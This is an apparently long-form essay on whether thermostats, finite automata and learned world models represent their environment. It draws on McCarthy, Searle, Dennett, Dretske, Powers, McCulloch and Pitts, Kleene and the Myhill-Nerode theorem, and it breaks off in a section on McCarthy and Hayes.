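# Whether automata and control systems can be said to represent their environment

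## The question and the terms it needs

Control systems and automata are machines whose behaviour fits their surroundings. A heater runs when the room is cold, and a lift stops at the floor where somebody pressed the button. Engineers, biologists and neural network researchers often describe such machines as knowing, tracking or modelling their environment. Philosophers have long disagreed about when that description is literally true and when it is only convenient for the person giving it.

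Even an outdoor lamp with a light sensor and a two-state controller raises the problem. The lamp is on in state 1 and off in state 2. A dim reading from the sensor puts the controller into state 1, a bright reading puts it into state 2, and anything in between leaves the state unchanged, so that the lamp does not flicker at dusk.

| Present state | Next state if dim | Next state if in between | Next state if bright | Lamp |
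|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | on |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 | off |

A neighbour who watches the lamp for a week will probably say that it comes on when it "thinks it's night". What would make that true, or even the more modest claim that state 1 represents night? Suppose a child puts a bucket over the sensor at noon and the lamp comes on. Perhaps the controller is now mistaken about the time of day. Or perhaps its state concerns only the light reaching the sensor, and it has made no mistake. The table above describes the controller completely, but it does not show which of these interpretations is correct.

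### States, loops, worlds and policies

A machine's state is its condition at a given moment, which together with its input determines what it does next. The in-between reading shows why the term is needed. With the same grey light on the sensor, the lamp may be on or off, depending on what came before, because a state can retain a little information about the past.

A finite automaton is a machine with finitely many states, a set of possible inputs and a fixed rule that gives the next state from the present state and the input. Most also have outputs. The lamp controller is one, and so is a turnstile that a coin unlocks and a push locks again. *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) uses a standard mathematical form for such devices, the Moore machine. It has a set of states X, a readout function r: X → A that gives an action for each state, and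 an update function u: X × S → X that gives the next state from the present state and the sensor reading. For the lamp, r(1) = on and u(2, dim) = 1. A finite automaton of this kind is a Moore machine in which X is finite.

A servomechanism measures a quantity, compares it with a target and acts to reduce the difference. A ship's steering engine, for instance, drives the rudder until its angle matches the angle set at the wheel. Servomechanisms depend on a feedback loop, in which a machine's output comes back to it as input. The lamp has no such loop as long as its own light misses the sensor, because it responds to daylight without affecting it. If the lamp shines strongly on its own sensor, there is a loop, but not a useful one, because the lamp's light makes it switch off each time it comes on, and this repeats until morning.

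A possible world is one complete way in which the machine and its surroundings could develop over time. For example, the lamp might have a week of clear skies in one world, while the bucket might arrive on Tuesday in another. Computer scientists tend to call this a run, and Fagin, Halpern and Vardi (1986), in *What Can Machines Know?*, identify a system with the set of its runs. Somebody has to decide which runs belong in the set, and much depends on that decision.

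The last term, policy, comes from work on agents that pursue goals. A policy is the rule an agent uses to choose actions, based on what it has observed and the goal it is given. For example, a hotel delivery robot's policy might include turning left at the lift when it has been asked to go to room 12.

### Five meanings of "represents"

The least demanding meaning of "represent" is that the machine's state carries information about the world. A state carries the information that p if p holds in every possible world and at every time at which the machine is in that state. If the sensor is clean and uncovered in every possible world, state 1 carries the information that it is not broad daylight, ignoring the first instant after power comes on. It does not carry the information that it is night, because some of those worlds have black thunderstorms at noon. If we also allow worlds in which a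 bucket covers the sensor, state 1 carries only the information that the sensor itself is not in bright light, even though the controller is the same. Fagin and colleagues call knowledge in this sense external, because a designer uses the notion to reason about the system and the machine need not be able to answer any questions.

The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science describes one of the looser versions, on which A indicates B if A merely makes B more probable. On that version, state 1 does indicate night despite the buckets, provided they are rare.

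People may also mean that the structure of the system mirrors the structure of its surroundings. A structural model is a system whose states and changes map onto those of another system, possibly in less detail. A favourite example is the waggle dance of the honey bee, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004, revised 2022) discusses. The length and direction of the dancer's run vary with the distance and direction of the nectar, so one rule links every possible dance to a place. The lamp has only two states, so it can mirror very little of the structure of its surroundings. Control theorists' large claims about structural models inside regulators need separate treatment.

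Mirroring is easy to find unless the mapping is restricted. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025) point out in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* that if any function may link a network's activity to the supposed model, one can always construct a model that fits, so they allow only functions from a class of simple ones chosen beforehand. A one-to-one match also holds in both directions, whereas representation does not. A town and its map share a layout, but nobody thinks the town represents the map.

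A representation must also be used, and many philosophers consider this requirement decisive. The philosopher Ruth Millikan holds that a representation always stands between a producer that makes it and a consumer that responds to it. In a frog, the visual system produces a signal when something small, dark and moving comes by, and the mechanism that controls the tongue consumes it. On her account, what the signal represents depends on what must be present for the consumer to do its job in the way that kept earlier frogs alive. That job is to feed the frog, so the signal means that frog food is present, not merely that something small and dark is. In the lamp, the sensor and controller could be seen as the producer and the switch as the consumer.

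Many philosophers also hold that a state represents only if it can misrepresent, that is, stand for a condition that does not hold. A belief that today is sunny, for example, is false on a rainy day. Strict information does not allow for such errors. If state 1 carries the information that it is not daylight, then it is not daylight. Fred Dretske, a philosopher who built his account of the mind on information, proposed that a representation is a state with the *function* of carrying information, since things with functions sometimes fail to perform them.

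Dretske also saw this difficulty. Certain marine bacteria contain tiny magnets that steer them along the earth's magnetic field, down into the oxygen-free sediment where they can live. A bar magnet held nearby can make them swim upward and die. The bacteria have made a mistake if the magnets' function is to indicate oxygen-free sediment, but not if it is to indicate the direction of the local magnetic field. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts, Dretske concluded that his theory as it stood could not count this as a clear case of error. The bucket over the sensor raises the same puzzle, except that here we could ask the manufacturer, who wanted a lamp that comes on at night. But that settles what the state is for by appeal to somebody outside the machine.

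Some writers are content with that, and they use the fifth meaning, in which a system represents its environment if an observer does well to describe it that way. Virgo and colleagues treat a model as part of a stance that an observer may take toward a system, in the spirit of the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who argued that one can treat a thing as if it had beliefs and goals. Two observers may ascribe different beliefs to the same machine. They add that the choice is not arbitrary, because the patterns in the machine's behaviour that make an interpretation possible are real.

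In *Representation in Cognitive Science*, Shea (2018) wants a stronger kind of meaning for minds, one that does not derive from an external interpreter. Words plausibly get their meaning from the thoughts of the people who use them, but if thoughts got their meaning in the same way, the explanation would never end. It is a separate question whether the states of machines need meaning of their own or can get it from people's thoughts, as words do.

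### A tree ring, a street map and a stopped clock

These five meanings would be less trouble if they always went together, but familiar objects pull them apart.

The number of rings in a tree stump matches the number of years the tree lived, as long as growing conditions were normal. Severe droughts and fires can leave a tree with fewer rings than years, so whether the ring count carries information about age depends, again, on whether such events are among the possible worlds. The rings also have a modest structure, since they lie in the order in which the years came, and a forester can usefully read them. But the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science notes that nothing in the tree itself reads the rings. It is also hard to see how the rings could be in error. If a drought has left the tree three rings short, only the forester who counts them gets the age wrong. Writers differ on whether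 to call this representation. The encyclopedia finds it awkward, while another entry, *Mental Representation*, groups tree rings with words and photographs because they all stand for something.

A ten-year-old street map in a drawer has a lot of structure, since its lines connect much as the streets do. It can be wrong, and it is wrong if the council has pulled down a bridge since the map was printed. For the same reason, it does not carry strict information about the bridge, because it looks the same whether or not the bridge is standing. Nobody is using the map to get anywhere while it stays in the drawer.

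The clock is an old example of Bertrand Russell's. In *My Philosophical Development*, he describes someone who believes that a stopped clock is going and happens to look at it when it shows the right time. That person has a true belief about the time but does not know the time. The position of the hands carries no information about the hour, because they stand in the same place at every hour. A working clock, in the example from *Beat the (Backward) Clock*, would not show half past four if the time were anything else. Yet people do act on stopped clocks, and miss trains. Judged by what clocks are for, a stopped clock is also wrong for nearly the whole day. So it has use and error without information, which is roughly the reverse of the tree. An observer who knows that it has stopped gains nothing by treating it as a guide to the time.

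The reader of each of these three objects is outside it. In the lamp, however, the switch that responds to the controller's state is part of the same device, and most machines that people credit with knowledge also contain the part that reads their state. This report compares nine cases, from a thermostat to agents trained on many goals, on the same five points: information, structure, use, error and the observer.

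### Two senses of "world model"

Machine learning researchers often speak of a "world model" where philosophers would speak of representation. They use the phrase to mean either an encoding of the world's present state in the machine's internal activity or a predictor of how the world changes. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (Physical Intelligence Team at Shanghai AI Laboratory, 2026) reports that the field has no consensus on what a world model fundamentally is. For the distinction between the two senses, it cites *Understanding World or Predicting Future?* (Ding et al., 2024), a survey that sorts the literature into work on internal representation and work on future prediction.

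A policy and a predictor are both functions that take a state as input. The policy gives the action a(t) to take in state s(t). *WoW* (2025), a paper on world models learned through physical interaction, writes the predictor as a function f that gives the state that would follow if a given action were taken in the present state. Without the higher-level plan that the paper also includes, this is s(t+1) = f(s(t), a(t)). The lamp controller has a rudimentary policy but no predictor, so it does not anticipate the dawn.

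*A Mechanistic View on Video Generation as World Models* (2026) treats encoding and prediction as two operations of a single system, which estimates the current state and then works out the next one. Combining them is natural, but either can be present without the other. Li and colleagues imagine a robot vacuum cleaner whose internal activity indicates its position on a simplified floor plan of the living room. This is an encoding, and it would remain one even if the robot could not predict where a turn of its wheels would take it. Conversely, they observe that a program could predict the next board in tic-tac-toe perfectly by looking up the sequence of moves in a table. They think it unhelpful to say that such a program has a model of the game. The Shanghai team give a more realistic example of a video generator that may produce very realistic futures but still be unreliable for control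 because it loses track of things that are out of view.

The five points also apply differently to the two senses. A claim about an encoding concerns what a particular state stands for, so one can immediately ask whether the state carries information, whether anything uses it and whether it could be wrong. A claim about a predictor is primarily about structure, because the predictor has to change as the world does.

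Researchers disagree about which sense should come first. The Shanghai team hold that, for physical systems, understanding the present situation is primary and prediction should serve it. They contrast this with the AI researcher Yann LeCun's programme, which puts prediction at the centre of reasoning and action. Ha and Schmidhuber's *World Models* (2018), which did much to popularise the phrase, divides an agent into a large network that learns a compressed spatial and temporal representation of its environment and a small controller that learns the policy. Li and colleagues, who consider only encodings of the present state, say that such a network does not necessarily contain a world model in their sense.

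## A thermostat and the beliefs ascribed to it

Philosophers debating whether machines have beliefs often use the thermostat as an example, partly because nobody disputes how it works. Any disagreement therefore has to be about what the word "belief" requires.

### The strip and the switch

The classic household thermostat contains a strip of two metals bonded face to face, such as brass and Invar, an iron-nickel alloy that hardly expands when it warms. As the temperature rises, the brass lengthens more than the Invar. Neither can slide along the other, so the strip curls, with the brass on the outside of the bend. Warming ten centimetres of brass by ten degrees Celsius lengthens it by only about a fiftieth of a millimetre, but the same warming moves the free end of a bonded strip ten centimetres long and one millimetre thick by more than a millimetre.

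That movement works a switch. As the room cools, the free end moves towards an electrical contact and closes a circuit, which starts the boiler. As the room warms, the strip bends back, the circuit opens and the boiler stops. Turning the dial shifts the strip relative to the contact, so the circuit closes at a different temperature. Many models have a small magnet that holds the contact shut until the strip pulls away hard enough. The switch therefore opens at a higher temperature than it closes at, which prevents it from switching rapidly on and off.

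The switch position thus depends on the temperature of the strip, the setting of the dial and, inside the gap, what happened earlier. It varies with the temperature of the room only because the strip and the air around it are usually about equally warm. Sunlight on the casing or a draught through the wall behind it can make their temperatures differ. As with the bucket over the lamp's sensor, a closed switch carries information about the room only if the possible worlds considered exclude such accidents. Fred Dretske allows for this by treating what a state indicates as relative to background conditions.

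### McCarthy's three beliefs

The computer scientist John McCarthy (1979), in *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines*, considers a thermostat that turns the heat on when the room is a degree too cold, turns it off when the room is a degree too hot, and otherwise leaves it alone. He ascribes to it three possible beliefs (that the room is too cold, too hot or OK) and the goal that the room should be OK. He does not ascribe to it any beliefs about whether the heat is on, the weather or the battle of Waterloo.

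In his view, ascribing a belief to a machine is legitimate when the ascription expresses the same information about the machine as it would about a person, and useful when it helps somebody understand, predict or repair the machine. He adds that an ascription carries information only if it distinguishes the machine's present state from other states it could be in, or from the states of other machines.

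McCarthy makes the ascription of beliefs more exact with a predicate B(s, p), which is true when we count the machine as believing the sentence p in state s. Anyone can write down such a predicate, so he sets conditions for a good one. He calls this a second-order definition because the conditions apply to a whole scheme of ascription instead of defining each belief separately. A good scheme fits our ideas of what the machine would believe, even if some of those beliefs are false.

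| What McCarthy asks of the beliefs | How the thermostat fares |
|---|---|
| They include obvious consequences of one another | It does no reasoning |
| They change sensibly, for instance through observation | They follow the temperature |
| They are as consistent as possible | They are |
| They make the machine's actions fairly rational, given its goals | It calls for heat when the room is too cold |
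| They fit anything the machine asserts | It only issues commands |
| They sometimes include beliefs about its own beliefs | It has none |
| They are few and stable, so long as they explain what it does | There are three |

The last condition keeps stones out. A stone neither changes nor does anything, so the most economical scheme assigns it no beliefs.

The thermostat's beliefs do not match the switch's two positions one to one. When the room is within the two-degree band, the thermostat "believes" that the room is OK, and the boiler may be on or off. The belief must therefore correspond to the bend of the strip, not the position of the switch, and knowing it does not tell us whether the boiler is running. To predict that, we'd also need to know whether the room was last too hot or too cold.

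McCarthy admits that nobody needs beliefs to understand a thermostat, and that he defends the ascription partly as a provocation, but he also has a practical use in mind. When his house became too hot upstairs, he asked whether the upstairs thermostat mistakenly believed that it was cold there, or whether the furnace thermostat mistakenly believed that the water was cold. Neither was mistaken, and the cause was a stuck valve. He also points out that the ascribed beliefs stay the same across thermostats that measure temperature in different ways. An electronic thermostat has no bending strip, but we can still predict that it will call for heat if it believes the room is too cold.

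I find the condition of legitimacy harder to satisfy than the condition of usefulness.

Someone told that Anna believes her room is too cold can expect her to shut the window, look for a jumper or ring the landlord. The same sentence about a thermostat supports only the expectation that it will call for heat. If somebody cuts the wires to the furnace, even that expectation fails, but McCarthy would still say that the thermostat knows whether the room is too cold, because saying so may help with the repair. He does not claim that it understands the concept "too cold", and he regards the structure of the sentence as part of our language, not the thermostat's.

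### Searle's objection

The philosopher John Searle attacks McCarthy in *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), the article that introduced the Chinese room, a thought experiment in which a man answers questions in Chinese by following rules for manipulating symbols he doesn't understand. Searle openly declines to argue that thermostats lack beliefs. He asserts that the study of the mind starts from certain facts, including that people have beliefs and thermostats don't, so a theory that denies this is false.

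Searle gives several reasons for denying that a thermostat has beliefs. Real beliefs have propositional content (they claim something) and conditions of satisfaction (the world must be a certain way for them to be true). They can also be strong or weak, nervous or secure, dogmatic or superstitious. And if the piece of metal on the wall has beliefs, a theory of mind can no longer explain what distinguishes minds from thermostats and livers. Searle thinks this difference must be intrinsic to the systems, since otherwise anybody could treat a hurricane as having a mind. He explains our ordinary talk about artefacts as metaphor. We use tools for our own purposes, so we find it natural to describe them as if they shared our mental states.

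These reasons differ in strength. A thermostat certainly can't hold a superstitious belief, but it isn't obvious that every believer must be able to. Content and conditions of satisfaction matter more, and McCarthy can partly answer Searle here, since "the room is too cold" plainly has both. But the content comes from a sentence McCarthy chose, and Searle wants to know what gives the thermostat any content of its own.

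McCarthy (1980) replied within months in *Comments on Searle's "Minds, Brains and Programs"*. He denies having said that all machinery has beliefs, and rules out telephones, light switches and calculators. In his view, ascribing beliefs to a system is useful only when somebody's knowledge of it is best expressed that way and the beliefs satisfy suitable axioms. He imagines telling a child that a candle held under the thermostat will fool it into thinking the room is too hot, so it will turn off the furnace. The child can then predict what will happen without learning anything about metals. McCarthy (1983) also quotes the instructions for an electric blanket, which warn that a control left on a cold window sill will "think" the entire room is cold and overheat the bed.

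This answers the complaint that minds would be everywhere, but it leaves Searle's demand for an intrinsic difference untouched, because McCarthy's test depends on what somebody knows about the system. The child's explanation also works perfectly well as a metaphor. (Virgo and colleagues have since proved that an observer can ascribe beliefs to every good regulator, which would not have reassured Searle.)

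In his more interesting reply, McCarthy compares thermostats to the numbers 0 and 1. Nobody needs a number system to deal with an empty collection or a single object, but a number system without 0 and 1 would be worse. Similarly, he thinks a formal theory of belief should cover the simple cases as well as the interesting ones. The comparison depends on that theory, however. We include 0 because it obeys the same arithmetic as other numbers, but no one has yet shown that thermostats and people obey the same laws of belief.

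### Tanks, trains and shivering occupants

In *True Believers*, Dennett (1981) proposes that a believer is any system whose behaviour we can reliably and voluminously predict by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. He calls this the intentional stance. The alternatives are the physical stance, in which we predict from the laws of physics, and the design stance, in which we assume that a thing will work as designed. We take the design stance when we expect an alarm clock to ring at the time it is set for, without caring whether it runs on a spring or a battery.

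One can describe a lectern as believing that it stands at the centre of the civilised world and wanting to stay there. Dennett doesn't count the lectern as a believer, because this description gives us no predictions that we didn't already have. The thermostat is a slightly better candidate, though engineers can manage without the intentional stance. *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* suggests a further requirement, a "unity condition". An animal seeks food in many ways, in response to different sensory inputs, and no single chemical explanation covers just those cases. Describing them all as attempts to get food therefore reveals something that a mechanistic account leaves out. A single bimetal thermostat hardly meets this condition, because the bending of the strip already explains every closing of the switch. McCarthy's point about different kinds of thermostat supplies some unity,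 but the design stance can supply it too.

For the sake of argument, Dennett grants the thermostat about half a dozen beliefs, including that the boiler is on or off. He then removes most of their content, because the thermostat has no concept of heat or of a boiler. Perhaps it believes only that some A is too F or too G, and that it should do K to make A more F. The same control mechanism could regulate the water in a tank or the speed of a train if it were connected to other sensors and machinery. Similarly, to make the outdoor lamp controller's table of states describe McCarthy's thermostat, we need only replace "dim" with "too cold", "bright" with "too hot" and the lamp with a boiler.

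The simple thermostat's state concerns a particular boiler only because somebody attached it to that boiler. Dennett then adds to the device step by step. He gives it an eye that can recognise huddled, shivering occupants, an ear so that people can tell it how cold it is, and enough geography to conclude that it is probably somewhere cold if it learns that it is in Winnipeg in December. He also gives it more to do, such as choosing the boiler fuel, buying it from the cheapest reliable dealer and checking the weather stripping.

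Each addition to the thermostat rules out some environments in which it could work. A controller with a single input that can be low, middling or high can regulate any quantity that its output can raise. If it also relies on shivering to confirm a low reading, it needs a second quantity that varies with the first in the right way, which a water tank lacks. If it orders fuel, it needs dealers and prices as well. In Dennett's more formal terms, the class of satisfactory models of its internal states shrinks as the device becomes more complex. Eventually only one interpretation is left in practice, though never in principle. We then say that the device has beliefs about heat and about this room, because we can't imagine anywhere else it would work.

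If its state is held fixed, the richer device can operate properly only in a very specific environment. If its state is free to change and the device is moved to a different environment, its sensors will drive it into a state that suits the new one. Dennett thinks this mutual constraint between state and environment is what people mean when they say that a system contains a representation of its surroundings.

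McCarthy makes a similar point when he compares finding a good scheme of beliefs to solving a cryptogram. He observes that people almost never find two different solutions unless the cryptogram is very short. A thermostat is like a very short cryptogram, because its behavior is simple enough to fit more than one scheme of beliefs. McCarthy and Dennett disagree about whether to ascribe to it a belief about the boiler, and nothing the thermostat does could settle the question.

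Searle would not accept that the additions help. In the same 1980 article, he imagines himself taking the place of the computer inside a robot with a television camera and working limbs. Some of the Chinese symbols he receives now come from the camera, and some of those he hands back move the robot's legs, but he doesn't know this and, he argues, still understands nothing. If he is right, extra sensors don't give a machine understanding. They may still help to determine which environment its states fit, and Dennett's argument answers that question best. Even there, his qualification "never in principle" matters, because a good enough simulation could supply the right inputs to a rich controller that had no room to heat.

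### A job of its own

Dennett's argument narrows down what a state is about, but it doesn't explain what makes the state wrong when somebody holds a candle under the strip. Dretske's answer is that a representation has the function of indicating something. A bent strip indicates the temperature whether or not anybody uses it, and so does the length of a metal bridge, but only the strip in the thermostat has the function of doing so. When a candle heats the strip, the strip fails to perform that function and misrepresents the room.

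In *Explaining Behavior* (1988), Dretske distinguishes what triggers an event from what set things up so that the trigger would have that effect. A fall in temperature triggers the closing of the thermostat's switch. Closing the switch starts a boiler rather than a doorbell because the person who wired it knew that the strip bends with temperature and wanted a warm house. The strip gets its job from that person's beliefs and purposes. The fact that it indicates temperature helps explain the wiring, but only through them.

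Learning can connect an internal state to behaviour without anyone installing the connection. After a jay eats a monarch butterfly and becomes ill, seeing another monarch produces an internal state that makes the jay turn away. The jay's nervous system formed this connection because the state had occurred together with butterflies that made the jay ill, so what the state indicated explains why it now controls behaviour. On Dretske's view, the state has acquired a function in the jay's own life. It can then fail to perform that function, for instance when the jay turns away from a harmless butterfly that looks like a monarch.

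We can test the claim on a thermostat that learns. Suppose an engineer gives a controller a bimetal strip, a light sensor and a microphone, without deciding which will operate the boiler. The occupants press a button whenever they are uncomfortable, and each press weakens the connections that were active just before it. After a month, the strip operates the boiler. Its connection to the boiler survived because its bending correlated with cold, so by Dretske's standard the strip now has a function that no designer gave it.

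However, the engineer decided that button presses would count as failures. Dretske can fairly reply that the jay did not choose to dislike being ill either, and that a state can acquire its particular job through learning even if the standard of success comes from elsewhere. This is a weaker kind of independence than "for itself" may suggest. The manufacturer could also copy the finished connections into a thousand new controllers. These would behave exactly like the first but would have learned nothing, and their strips would apparently get their jobs from the manufacturer. Someone who examined only the machines could not tell which strip had acquired its job through learning.

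During that month, the strip and the room were always about equally warm, so the training also gives no obvious reason to say that the strip's job is to indicate the temperature of the room and not just its own. Dretske had addressed this problem in "Misrepresentation" (1986), the paper in which he discusses the magnetic bacteria. His answer is that a system may have several ways of detecting the same condition and be able to learn new ones. Suppose the controller learns to respond to shivering, and later to complaints, with the same internal state that the strip produces. No particular input then accompanies that state throughout the controller's history, but a cold room does, so the cold room is the better candidate for what the state is supposed to indicate. Dretske reaches much the same conclusion as Dennett here, but he requires a history of learning, while Dennett requires only the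 finished device.

### Readiness and control

The papers collected in Donald MacKay's *Information, Mechanism and Meaning* (1969) give an account that doesn't begin with belief. MacKay, a British physicist who worked on information theory and the brain, held that what a system knows lies in its conditional readiness, meaning what it is prepared to do in pursuit of its goals if given circumstances arise. For example, someone who hears that the front step is icy may stay in an armchair all evening, but the news has still changed how they would walk if the doorbell rang.

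A thermostat has two such states of readiness at any one setting of the dial. When the switch is closed, the thermostat is ready to open it if the strip reaches the upper threshold, and when the switch is open, the thermostat is ready to close it if the strip reaches the lower one. While the boiler is off, this readiness is the same whether McCarthy would ascribe the belief "too hot" or "OK". MacKay's account therefore fits what the machine does more closely than the three beliefs do, although somebody still has to say what the machine's goal is. The thermostat's readiness is also very limited, since cold can change which threshold will trigger the switch next, but no experience can give the thermostat a new kind of response.

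The American control theorist William Powers, in *Behavior: The Control of Perception* (1973), argues that a control system governs its own perceptual signal, meaning the signal that its sensor produces. Suppose a heater can vary its output continuously, unlike the on-off boiler. Let p be the perceptual signal, r the reference value it should have, o the warming that the heater provides and d the temperature that the room would have without it. If the sensor is accurate and G is the strength of the response, then

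o = G(r − p) and p = o + d, so p = (Gr + d)/(1 + G).

With r = 20 and G = 50, a room that would be at 5 degrees without heating gives a signal of about 19.7. If colder weather would bring the unheated room to −5, the signal falls only to about 19.5, while the warming from the heater rises by almost ten degrees. This large change in output keeps the signal nearly constant.

If a candle under the sensor makes it read eight degrees too high, the signal stays close to 20 in the milder weather, but the room settles at about 12. McCarthy would say that the candle has given the thermostat a false belief about the room's temperature. In Powers's terms, the system is still controlling the same signal well.

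Powers also gives observers a way to find out which quantity a system controls, which is to disturb the quantity they suspect and see whether the system acts to cancel the disturbance. Warming the far corner of a room has no effect on a bimetal thermostat as long as the strip stays at the same temperature, but warming the strip alone makes the boiler cut out. The thermostat therefore controls the temperature of the strip, whatever the manufacturer intended. The manufacturer's intentions do matter when we call the resulting cold room a mistake, because the device was sold to keep rooms warm.

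The thermostat's target also comes from outside it, from whoever turns the dial. Powers proposed that animals contain many control systems arranged in levels, with the higher ones setting the reference values for those below.

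## A finite automaton and the histories its states stand for

A thermostat responds mostly to the current temperature of its strip. Many other machines respond to past events, and we can ask how much information about the past their current state retains.

A pulse counter is about the smallest example. It receives electrical pulses along one wire and outputs whether the number so far is even or odd. Time is divided into separate moments, each with one pulse or none. The counter starts in state E.

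| Present state | Next state if no pulse | Next state if pulse | Report |
|---|---|---|---|
| E | E | O | even |
| O | O | E | odd |

An input history can be written as a string such as 0110, where 1 marks a moment with a pulse and 0 a moment without one. Starting in E, the counter responds to this history by moving to E, O, E and E in turn. The histories 1001 and 0000 also leave it in E. State E therefore stands for the set of histories with an even number of 1s, and O stands for the set with an odd number. Of the 1,024 possible histories of ten moments, 512 lead to each state.

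State O carries the information that the number of pulses is odd if, in every possible world, the counter starts in E and never misses a pulse. If we also allow worlds in which the counter starts in O, each state is compatible with every history, so neither carries any information about the number of pulses, even though the table has not changed.

### What a nerve net can know

In *A Logical Calculus of the Ideas Immanent in Nervous Activity* (1943), Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts study networks of idealised neurons. At each moment a neuron either fires or stays quiet, and it fires if enough of the neurons that excite it fired a moment earlier and none of those that inhibit it did. McCulloch and Pitts treat each firing as equivalent to a proposition about what caused it.

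That proposition often contains an "or". If either of two neurons is enough to excite a third, the third neuron's firing doesn't show which of them caused it. Loops also lose information about time. A neuron that excites itself will keep firing forever once another neuron has set it off, so its firing shows that it was set off but not when. Someone who knows the wiring and the complete present state can work out the next state, but generally not the previous one. McCulloch and Pitts conclude that our knowledge of the world is "incomplete as to space and indefinite as to time".

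They also use a net to explain the illusion that a cold object feels warm when it touches the skin for only a moment. If the object stays there, it feels cold. In their net, the neuron for warmth fires if the heat receptor fired one moment ago, or if the cold receptor fired three moments ago but not two moments ago. The neuron for cold fires only if the cold receptor has fired for two moments in a row.

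If we mean only the information it carries, a firing of the warmth neuron stands for "heat just now, or cold that stopped shortly before", which is true after a brief cold touch. Calling the feeling of heat an illusion assumes that the neuron's function is to indicate heat. McCulloch and Pitts draw a different lesson, that the match between perception and the outside world depends on the particular net connecting them.

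Their argument from "or" isn't completely general, because a chain of ten neurons can preserve the last ten inputs by passing signals along. But histories can be any length and a finite net has only so many states, so different histories must eventually lead to the same state. This is true of any finite machine, however it is wired. McCulloch and Pitts call this loss the counterpart of the abstraction that makes knowledge useful. The pulse counter needs only two states, however many pulses arrive, because its state doesn't depend on when they arrive.

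### Kleene's regular events

The logician Stephen Kleene took up the subject at the RAND Corporation in the summer of 1951. He found McCulloch and Pitts's treatment of nets with loops obscure, thought he had a counterexample to one of its formulas, and worked out his own treatment. In *Representation of Events in Nerve Nets and Finite Automata*, Kleene (1951) asks which events a finite automaton can represent. He uses "event" to mean any property of the input history up to the present, such as "there was a pulse two moments ago" or "the number of pulses is odd".

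In Kleene's sense, an automaton represents an event if it is in one of a certain group of states exactly when the event has occurred. This is a stricter condition than carrying information about the event, because the automaton must also be in one of those states whenever the event has occurred. Kleene looks inside the machine because events affect later actions. If a robot acts differently depending on whether something happened an hour ago, its state must have differed in the meantime. However, his definition does not require anything to respond to the state.

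The simplest events concern a fixed number of the most recent moments, and Kleene calls them definite. From these he builds the regular events with three operations. Given events E and F, he allows "E or F", "F and then immediately E", and "F and then E any number of times, including none". The event that the pulse counter represents in state O is regular. In the notation that later became standard, where a star means "repeated any number of times, including none", it is

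0\*10\*(10\*10\*)\*.

The first part, 0\*10\*, allows exactly one pulse with any amount of quiet around it. The bracketed part adds two more pulses each time it repeats, so the total is always odd.

Kleene proved that finite automata can represent all the regular events and no others. One of his examples of an event they cannot represent is that pulses have come at every perfect square moment so far (1, 4, 9, 16 and so on) and at no other moment. Suppose an automaton does represent this event, with ten states that mean "yes, so far", and that pulses arrive correctly up to moment 36. The next pulse is due at moment 49, so the automaton must stay in "yes" states for the twelve moments from 37 to 48. It has only ten such states, so it must enter one of them twice. While no pulse arrives, each state determines the next, so the automaton then keeps repeating the same cycle of "yes" states. If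 no pulse comes at moment 49, the event has failed but the automaton is still in a "yes" state. An automaton with more states would fail in the same way at a later square.

A person with a pencil and enough paper could easily check for squares. Kleene notes that one might regard a Turing machine, which has an unlimited tape, as a finite automaton that stores information in its surroundings and retrieves it later. So the limit applies to what a machine can hold in its own states, and it changes if we count the paper as part of the machine.

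Kleene's theorem also assumes that the automaton starts in a known state at a known moment. Kleene proves that if its past were infinite, it could represent only definite events, so the pulse counter could not represent "odd". Even definite events can be misrepresented just after the automaton starts. In Kleene's invented example, the Tuvian navy orders robots that leave a ship once they have smelled no rats for three hours and then see land. Three moments after the crew connect the batteries in harbour, all the robots jump overboard, because their internal neurons are quiet when the power comes on, just as they would be after three hours without rats.

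Kleene calls this a hallucination. He says that a net whose inner neurons all start quiet "would not know" whether stimulation had been absent or the net had only just come into existence. The quiet state carries only the information that there have been no rats for three hours or that the robot has only just been switched on. The robots, like the lamp under the bucket, are therefore wrong only in relation to their job.

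### When two histories need different states

Kleene's theorem shows which events finite automata can represent, but not how many states each event requires. Rabin and Scott's *Finite Automata and Their Decision Problems* (1959) treated automata as instruments for sorting finite tapes, which are written-out histories. An automaton needs different states for two histories only if the difference could affect how it sorts tapes that begin with them.

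John Myhill and Anil Nerode made this exact in the late 1950s, Nerode in the four pages of *Linear automaton transformations* (1958). Let L be the set of histories after which the machine should answer "yes". As Marzouk (2020), in *On Computability, Learnability and Extractability of Finite State Machines*, states the relation, two histories w and v are equivalent if, for every continuation z,

wz is in L exactly when vz is in L.

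Two histories therefore need different states exactly when adding some continuation to both gives a string in L for one but not the other. Histories that don't need different states belong to the same class. By the Myhill-Nerode theorem, a finite automaton can recognise L if and only if there are finitely many classes. The smallest such automaton has one state for each class and is unique except for the names of its states.

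In the pulse counter, the histories 1 and 11 need different states because their correct reports differ even under the empty continuation. The histories 1 and 10110 both contain an odd number of pulses. Any continuation adds the same number of pulses to each, so their correct reports will always agree and one state is enough for both. Histories fall into exactly two classes, odd and even, so a counter with four states would have two more than it needs.

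Sometimes the difference between two histories shows only later. A café till that makes every third coffee free charges for both the first and the second, but it must be in a different state after each, because the next coffee is free only after the second. No finite number of states is enough for Kleene's squares. Suppose one correct history ends at moment 4 and another at moment 9. If four quiet moments and then a pulse follow each, the new pulse falls at 9 in the first case, which is right, and at 14 in the second, which is wrong. The same method separates histories ending at any two different squares, so there are infinitely many classes.

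According to the theorem, a state stands for a set of past histories, but which histories belong in the set depends on what the machine may still have to do. The theorem also lets an outsider distinguish states using only the machine's answers, and researchers have since used it to test trained networks in this way.

### What an automaton can do

*Some Philosophical Problems from the Standpoint of Artificial Intelligence* (McCarthy and Hayes, 1969) uses automata for a different purpose, to find a sense of "can" that is wider than "will". McCarthy and Hayes needed this because they wanted a program to choose between actions by working out what it could achieve, even though the program is deterministic and will do only one thing.

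"Some Philosophical Problems from the Standpoint of Artificial Intelligence" models the world as a system of automata that send signals to one another. To find out what one automaton can do, we disconnect its outgoing lines and imagine putting our own signals on them. The automaton can bring about a condition if some sequence of those signals would eventually produce it, regardless of how the automaton would actually choose its signals.

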